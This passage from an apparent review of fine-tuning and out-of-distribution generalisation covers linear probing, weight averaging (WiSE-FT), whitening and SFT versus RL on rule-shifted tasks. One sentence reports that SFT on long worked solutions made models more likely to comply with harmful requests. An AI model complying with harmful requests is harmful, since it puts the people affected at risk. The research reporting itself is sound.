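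In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues adapted a vision transformer to one DomainNet style at a time with seven methods, including probing and full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the other styles closely followed accuracy on the training style, with no trade-off. Weak features may also explain this result, which seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues' findings. The transformer had learned its features from ImageNet photographs. Kumar and colleagues had used CLIP on DomainNet, warning that ImageNet features are too weak there for probing to have a reliable advantage.

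In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied what makes frozen features useful by training 8,604 linear probes on the layers of 64 networks. The probes were trained on labelled images from new datasets, so the results concern transfer to new tasks rather than an unseen shift. In many networks, the last layers had lost information that the new tasks needed. A probe near the end of the network reached 64% of the best layer's accuracy when pre-training used no augmentation, and 78% when it used crops and flips. Pre-training with more classes and larger images also helped.

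LP-FT may only postpone the distortion if the task requires a feature that pre-training missed. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) simulates a network that starts with 20 correct features and has to learn a 21st. Linear probing makes the known features compensate for the missing one. If the features are perpendicular and equally long, and data are unlimited, each known feature gets a weight about 4% too large. The last layer must therefore change again once the new feature appears, and the known features change with it. In the simulation, LP-FT did well at first, but its test error then rose, and its features ended up about as distorted as after full fine-tuning.

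Two alternatives kept the known features nearly intact, though they needed more training. One trains the last layer much faster than the rest, and the other penalises changes to the pre-trained hidden weights. Kumar and colleagues had tried both on Living-17 and found LP-FT better. Living-17 consists of ImageNet photographs, and the network had already trained on ImageNet without labels, so it may have had few features left to learn. The simulation also has no distribution shift.

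LP-FT has also done well in federated learning, where institutions train a shared model without pooling their data and then each adapt it. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), LP-FT consistently beat the other ways of adapting the model, and on DomainNet greater distortion was associated with larger losses of overall accuracy.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

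Kumar and colleagues blame the untrained last layer, but CLIP can do without one, because the captions for each class already provide a working classifier. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started from that classifier, and fine-tuning on ImageNet still reduced accuracy under shift. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights $\theta_0$ from before fine-tuning with the weights $\theta_1$ from after it:

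$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The averaged model needs no extra training and runs as fast as a single network. Both groups used the same CLIP vision transformer, so their results can be compared. The last column shows mean accuracy across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A.

| Method | Study | ImageNet | Four shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | Wortsman and colleagues | 68.3% | 59.4% |
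| Linear probing | Kumar and colleagues | 79.7% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuning, new last layer | Kumar and colleagues | 81.7% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning, last layer from captions | Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3% | 54.9% |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha=0.5$ | Wortsman and colleagues | 81.7% | 64.4% |

Fine-tuning lowered performance under shift by 11 points with a new last layer and by 4.5 points with the layer from the captions. This fits the distortion theory, although the two groups also trained with different settings. The remaining 4.5-point drop suggests that a poor last layer is not the only cause.

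It is surprising that averaging works. The average of two networks trained separately from random weights usually does no better than guessing, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Fine-tuning seems to stay in a region around the starting point where every network on the straight line between the two sets of weights performs well. Wortsman and colleagues observe this but do not prove it.

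When only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, which makes the benefit easier to understand. The original CLIP is more confident on shifted images, and the fine-tuned classifier is more confident on ImageNet. Suppose CLIP scores a drawing of a dog 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", while the fine-tuned classifier scores it 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the combined model correctly picks "dog", as the more confident classifier, CLIP, did.

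WiSE-FT with $\alpha=0.5$ also beat ordinary fine-tuning on six further shifts, by 3.5 points on satellite photographs, 6.2 on wildlife photographs (iWildCam) and between 1.7 and 23.2 on the others, and it never lost more than 0.3 points on ID data. But *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that the same weight average improved every method it tried on DomainNet and none on iWildCam, where the original CLIP is poor. The benefit on iWildCam evidently depends on details of the fine-tuning.

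### Choosing the mixing weight without target data

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is also a hyperparameter, and the value that works best on ImageNet is not the best under distribution shift. These are Wortsman and colleagues' results for the same vision transformer, with ObjectNet added to the average as a fifth shifted test set.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Average of five shifted test sets |
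|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CLIP) | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 58.1% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 69.9% | 80.1% | 63.0% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 82.6% | 73.2% | 75.2% | 60.6% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 53.8% |

Choosing the mixture by ID validation would give a value around 0.7. Under shift, that is about three points worse than the best value but almost seven points better than ordinary fine-tuning. The best value also depends on the target. It is 0.7 for the replica of ImageNet and about 0.25 for paintings and other renditions, so a developer who doesn't know the target can't know the best mixture.

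Wortsman and colleagues recommend averaging the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights equally, with a coefficient of 0.5, when nothing is known about the target. This seems sensible, though they judged it by results on shifted test sets, so the default already contains some information about typical shifts. Using this default takes less compute than searching over learning rates. In their experiments, two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under shift as much as eight points apart. Averaging made the choice of learning rate matter much less.

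*ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a model for finding clothes in product photographs, selects $\alpha$ on the same benchmarks it uses for evaluation and argues that tuning a single number can hardly cause overfitting. This is a fair argument about overfitting to random noise, but the best $\alpha$ differs between targets, so the chosen value may suit those benchmarks better than an unseen domain.

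A more convincing approach is to choose the mixing weight $\alpha$ on some shifts and test it on another. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) does this for object detectors that lose the ability to name objects outside their fine-tuning data. For each of six cases, it chose $\alpha$ using the other five, allowing an average loss of at most one point on the fine-tuning task. The chosen value was always between 0.25 and 0.27, and the gain on the held-out case was within 0.25 points of the best possible in hindsight. However, this approach requires data from several comparable shifts.

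*RoFt-Mol* (2025), on models of molecules, gives each layer its own mixing weight, chosen by validation loss. This allows a better mixture, but if the validation data are ID, it also gives the search more ways to shift the mixture towards the fine-tuned weights.

An averaged model does not always beat both of the models it was made from. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a study of speech recognition, the averaged model got 8.71% of words wrong on an OOD test, while the two original models got 7.95% and 9.18% wrong.

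### Preserving the features during training

Newer methods try to prevent the loss of robustness instead of repairing it afterwards. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP-like models while preserving the arrangement of their features, because the distances between features reflect similarities in meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) matches the best existing methods on ImageNet and its variants while changing only the image network. It also beats WiSE-FT, for which it reports the same 81.7% and 64.4% as the table above. WiSE-FT, the simple average from 2021, is therefore still a standard baseline.

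*Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that averaging kept accuracy on other domains but lost some of the gain on the new task, which was recognising individual products. Penalising changes to the network's features worked better, especially when the penalty used general images from outside the task. The distortion theory suggests that general images help because the penalty then also holds the features of non-product images in place. Product photographs alone can't be used to measure how those features change relative to the last layer.

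### Whitening the features before linear probing

Preserving features does not help if the last layer relies on the wrong ones. Linear probing on Waterbirds can still learn to recognise the background. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace part of this problem to the usual penalty on large weights. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features in direction $k$, and $v_k$ is the probe's weight after rescaling that direction to a variance of 1, the penalty is proportional to

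$$\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the background feature has five times the standard deviation of the feature for the bird's shape, its variance is 25 times as large, and the probe incurs only one twenty-fifth of the penalty for relying on it to the same degree. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. It can be done without labels for the background and without knowing that a spurious correlation exists.

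In an artificial example, the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the reliable one. The example also has more noise features than training examples, so an ordinary probe can use the spurious feature to classify most examples and the noise features to memorise the exceptions. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that whitening gives for very large datasets. With the values from their simulation, the reliable feature contributes about 0.97 to the average score of an example where both features agree with the label, and the spurious one contributes only 0.02.

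On real data, a pre-trained network was first fine-tuned on the biased task, and a new probe was then trained on its features. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points and also helped significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the shortcut. On Waterbirds, whitening also improved Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups, but it did not improve that method significantly on the other two datasets.

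Whitening helps only if the spurious features are the ones with high variance. In Yoshida and Nitanda's experiment, the high-variance feature was digit shape. The optimiser K-FAC, which evens out directions in much the same way as whitening, did badly when shape was the reliable feature.

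## Language models trained on one set of rules and tested on another

Fine-tuning can also make a language model ignore part of its instructions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pre-trained model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. The prompt included the new rules, so the model had all the information it needed.

The model is Llama-3.2-Vision, which has 11 billion parameters and accepts text and images. In the first task, it is given four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of these cards. For an ace, a 3, a king and a 6, 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 is correct under the training rule, and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 is correct under the test rule. The second task is to follow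 directions through city streets. The model turns by compass direction ("north") in training and by relative direction ("slightly left") in the test.

Chu and colleagues compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a prompt $x$ with an expert's answer $y$ and minimises

$$-\sum_t\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for each successive piece of the answer. The model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training raises the expected score. A correct equation earned 5 points, a valid equation with the wrong total lost 1, and a valid equation with numbers that were not on the cards lost 2. The model had up to five attempts at each hand and saw the program's verdict after each one.

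Both methods started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which had already gone through some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives OOD accuracy, measured per hand for the card task and per step for navigation.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
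| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Chu and colleagues show ID accuracy only as curves. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) lists ID gains of 15.3 and 27.4 points for the two card tasks and 15.0 and 3.3 points for navigation, which appear to come from the same RL runs. RL therefore raised both ID and OOD accuracy. When Jin and colleagues repeated SFT on the text version of the card game, ID accuracy tripled while OOD accuracy fell by more than two thirds.

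The damage from SFT is clearer than the benefit of RL. The percentages for the text card game fit a test of 234 hands, the number Jin and colleagues used. If the test was that size, the model solved eight more hands after RL than at the starting checkpoint. That could be luck in a single test, although RL improved results on all four tasks. In another experiment, the model trained on routes in New York and then navigated in cities around the world. Its success rate rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT. The test had only 18 routes, so the model completed eleven more routes after RL and one fewer after SFT.

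The RL gain also depended on repeated attempts. OOD accuracy on the card game rose by 0.5 points with one attempt per hand and by 6.0 points with ten. SFT normally used single, perfect answers. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the program's feedback, but OOD accuracy still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than from its data.

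### Varied prompts as augmentation

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. In ordinary SFT, every prompt contains the same sentence about the face cards, so the model can reach a low loss without using it. As with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' daylight photographs, the training data doesn't determine how the model handles a change to that sentence.

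To test their explanation, Lin and colleagues stated a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. Llama-3.1-8B got 68% of these hands right, close to its 71% on ordinary hands, but 0% when scored by the rule in the prompt. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it applied the wrong rule. Results were similar in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, when the prompt gave the four moves new names. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception in the card game, where it kept some ability to follow new rules.

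Lin and colleagues then varied the training prompts. In Sokoban they replaced the names of the moves with random words, and in the card game they gave the face cards several values, such as 8 or 9. Unlike a crop or a flip, this form of augmentation also changes the correct answer. The model has to read the rule, because the cards alone no longer determine the answer.

The table shows Llama's results on the card game. "Worked reasoning" means that the training answers include the steps that lead to the equation.

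| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT, both | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

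Varied prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy when face cards counted as 5, but almost none under the rule from Chu and colleagues. That rule requires the model both to use 13 as the value of a king and to calculate with numbers above 10, which never occurred in training. Varied prompts address only the first of these two shifts. In Sokoban, they raised Qwen's accuracy with renamed moves from 0% to between 84% and 92%, but did not help when there was a second box.

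Worked reasoning helped with both shifts. However, the worked answers came from another model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the same task with RL, so SFT partly trained the model to imitate the results of RL. They also used oracle selection, reporting the checkpoint with the best average over the ID and OOD tests for each method.

Penalizing movement away from the pre-trained weights also made the model follow new instructions better, but it lowered in-distribution (ID) accuracy. With a weak penalty, Llama scored 93% on ID Sokoban puzzles and 2–5% when the moves were renamed. With a strong penalty, it scored 77% on ID puzzles and 48–67% with renamed moves. Someone tuning the penalty on ID validation data would choose the weak one.

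Models that use software tools have similar problems. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) renamed tools, changed their output format and altered what they calculate. Accuracy fell for both SFT and RL models. The SFT models relied on familiar tool names, while the RL models understood the tools better but were bad at recognising impossible tasks. Lv and colleagues propose adding altered names and faulty tool outputs to the SFT examples, which extends the idea of varied prompts to the whole interaction.

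### The best checkpoint for the new rule

Developers save many checkpoints during training and have to choose one to keep. Jin and colleagues tracked OOD accuracy during SFT on the card game and found that it peaked early, around checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen. The table shows one of their runs.

| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 16.2% |
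| 300 | 37.2% | 16.2% |
| 600 | 50.0% | 11.5% |
| 900 | 70.1% | 5.1% |
| 1,200 | 76.1% | 4.7% |

Training loss and in-distribution test loss kept falling, so neither could serve as a warning. The loss on the new rule was also misleading, because it began to rise at checkpoint 50 while accuracy on that rule was still improving. Jin and colleagues explain that the model was misreading the face cards more often, which raised the loss, but was getting better at arithmetic when it read them correctly.

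A developer who selects a checkpoint by ID accuracy would keep the last one and lose most of the OOD accuracy. Stopping at the peak of OOD accuracy also has a drawback, because the model then solves only a quarter of ordinary hands. The exact peak is uncertain, since an accuracy of 16% on 234 test hands has a standard error of about 2.4 points, but the fall to 4.7% is much too large to be noise.

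RL recovered some of the lost OOD accuracy but generally did not exceed the early peak. RL worked when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model already solved roughly 40–80% of ID hands and so received a useful mix of rewards and penalties. Jin and colleagues think RL helps because it rewards any correct equation, whereas SFT penalises 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 if the expert wrote the equally correct 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1. Their result means that some of what looked like new ability after RL in Chu and colleagues' experiment may have existed earlier in SFT.

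They found a related pattern with broader training on mathematics and reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on OOD tests such as science questions and instruction-following fell from 55.3% to 51.1% during SFT, then rose to 54.6% with RL. The "peak" checkpoint, at 55.3%, has the same scores as the model before fine-tuning, so SFT only reduced existing ability here. This may involve the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe.

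Stopping training early can also be a mistake. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained newer models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. On several tests in other subjects, accuracy first fell, then recovered and passed its starting value. After eight passes through the data, Qwen3-14B's accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on science. After a single pass, accuracy on other subjects had risen only slightly, and in some cases it had fallen.

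The recovery was weaker in smaller models, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered Qwen3-14B's science score to 38.4%. Training on the long solutions improved reasoning in new subjects but also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Jin and colleagues saw a decline where Ren and colleagues saw a recovery, and it isn't clear why. Both used worked reasoning in their broader experiments, but their models, training length and tests all differed. Selecting checkpoints by ID validation would have worked fairly well in Ren and colleagues' experiments, because mathematics accuracy also improved late in training. On the card game, it would have led to one of the worst checkpoints for the new rule.

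Validation loss can be a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint even without a distribution shift. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared ways of choosing a checkpoint across 75 training runs, most of them on mathematics. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint. In a subset of 60 runs, choosing by the accuracy of generated answers did about as well as keeping the last checkpoint (a difference of 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35).

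### More varied answers and newer models

Later work has also weakened the claim that SFT can only memorise. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on many more answers than SFT. In their experiment, RL on mathematics generated eight answers per problem and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse with one correct answer per problem, but came close to RL with about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced. With 138,000 answers, most of them wrong, it did about as well. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain useful steps, and that larger collections include more of the rare solution methods.

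SFT overtook RL when 90% of its training answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, but this recipe requires running RL first. Some of the differences may also come from how the models formatted their answers. After SFT on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 10%, so it probably failed to give its choices in the expected format.

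Varied SFT data can help even when RL follows. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), a model fine-tuned on more varied examples solved 16.9 percentage points more problems within eight attempts, on task types absent from SFT. RL did include those task types, so they were not entirely new to the model.

For the strongest current models, applying an unfamiliar rule can be much easier than discovering it. *Witness* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) tests models on puzzles in which they must draw a path through a grid without knowing which paths are valid. The best of 18 models, Fable-5, solved 24% of the levels in the private test games. On the first five levels of a separate set of games, Opus-5 scored 59.9 on a scale that compares its efficiency with people's. When Ning and colleagues told it the rules, it scored 97.8 and solved all five levels in every game. However,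 they had not fine-tuned Opus-5 on a single fixed rule, so the result does not show that it would keep this ability after narrow SFT.

After RL on some of these games, a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on others with different rules rose from 2.1 to 5.4. A 9-billion-parameter model did not improve. RL can therefore transfer to new rules in a current model, but the gain is small and accuracy remains very low.

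### What can count as unseen

Llama had probably seen the new card values before fine-tuning. Web pages about card games often count a jack as 11 and a king as 13, and its earlier training data surely included numbers above 10. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests defining OOD separately for each stage of training. By that definition, the rule is OOD for fine-tuning but probably in-distribution for pre-training. A developer may therefore only need to preserve an ability the model already has, instead of teaching a new one.

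It is harder to show that an input is also new to pre-training, because many developers do not publish their data. Where the data are public, researchers can measure the overlap, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for CLIP. *OODBench* (2026) estimates with 95% confidence that, for at least 90% of open image-text models, at most 5% of its OOD material overlaps with their training data. The estimate does not cover closed models.

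Another solution is to control all of the model's training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model trained from scratch on machine-written stories with almost no typing errors, then adds errors to the test stories. The errors are almost certainly new to the model, but a small model trained on simple stories may respond to them differently from a large model.

For a model trained on much of the web, the clearest cases of unseen shift involve information that did not exist or was not public during training. Wang and colleagues give later events and private documents as examples. If the correct answer depends on such a fact, the model needs access to a source that contains it, because better hyperparameters and altered copies of old examples cannot supply it. It is harder to tell whether a rule is new. Ning and colleagues generated new puzzles and kept the test games private,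 but they could check a rule's novelty only against their own collection, and a similar rule may well exist somewhere on the web.
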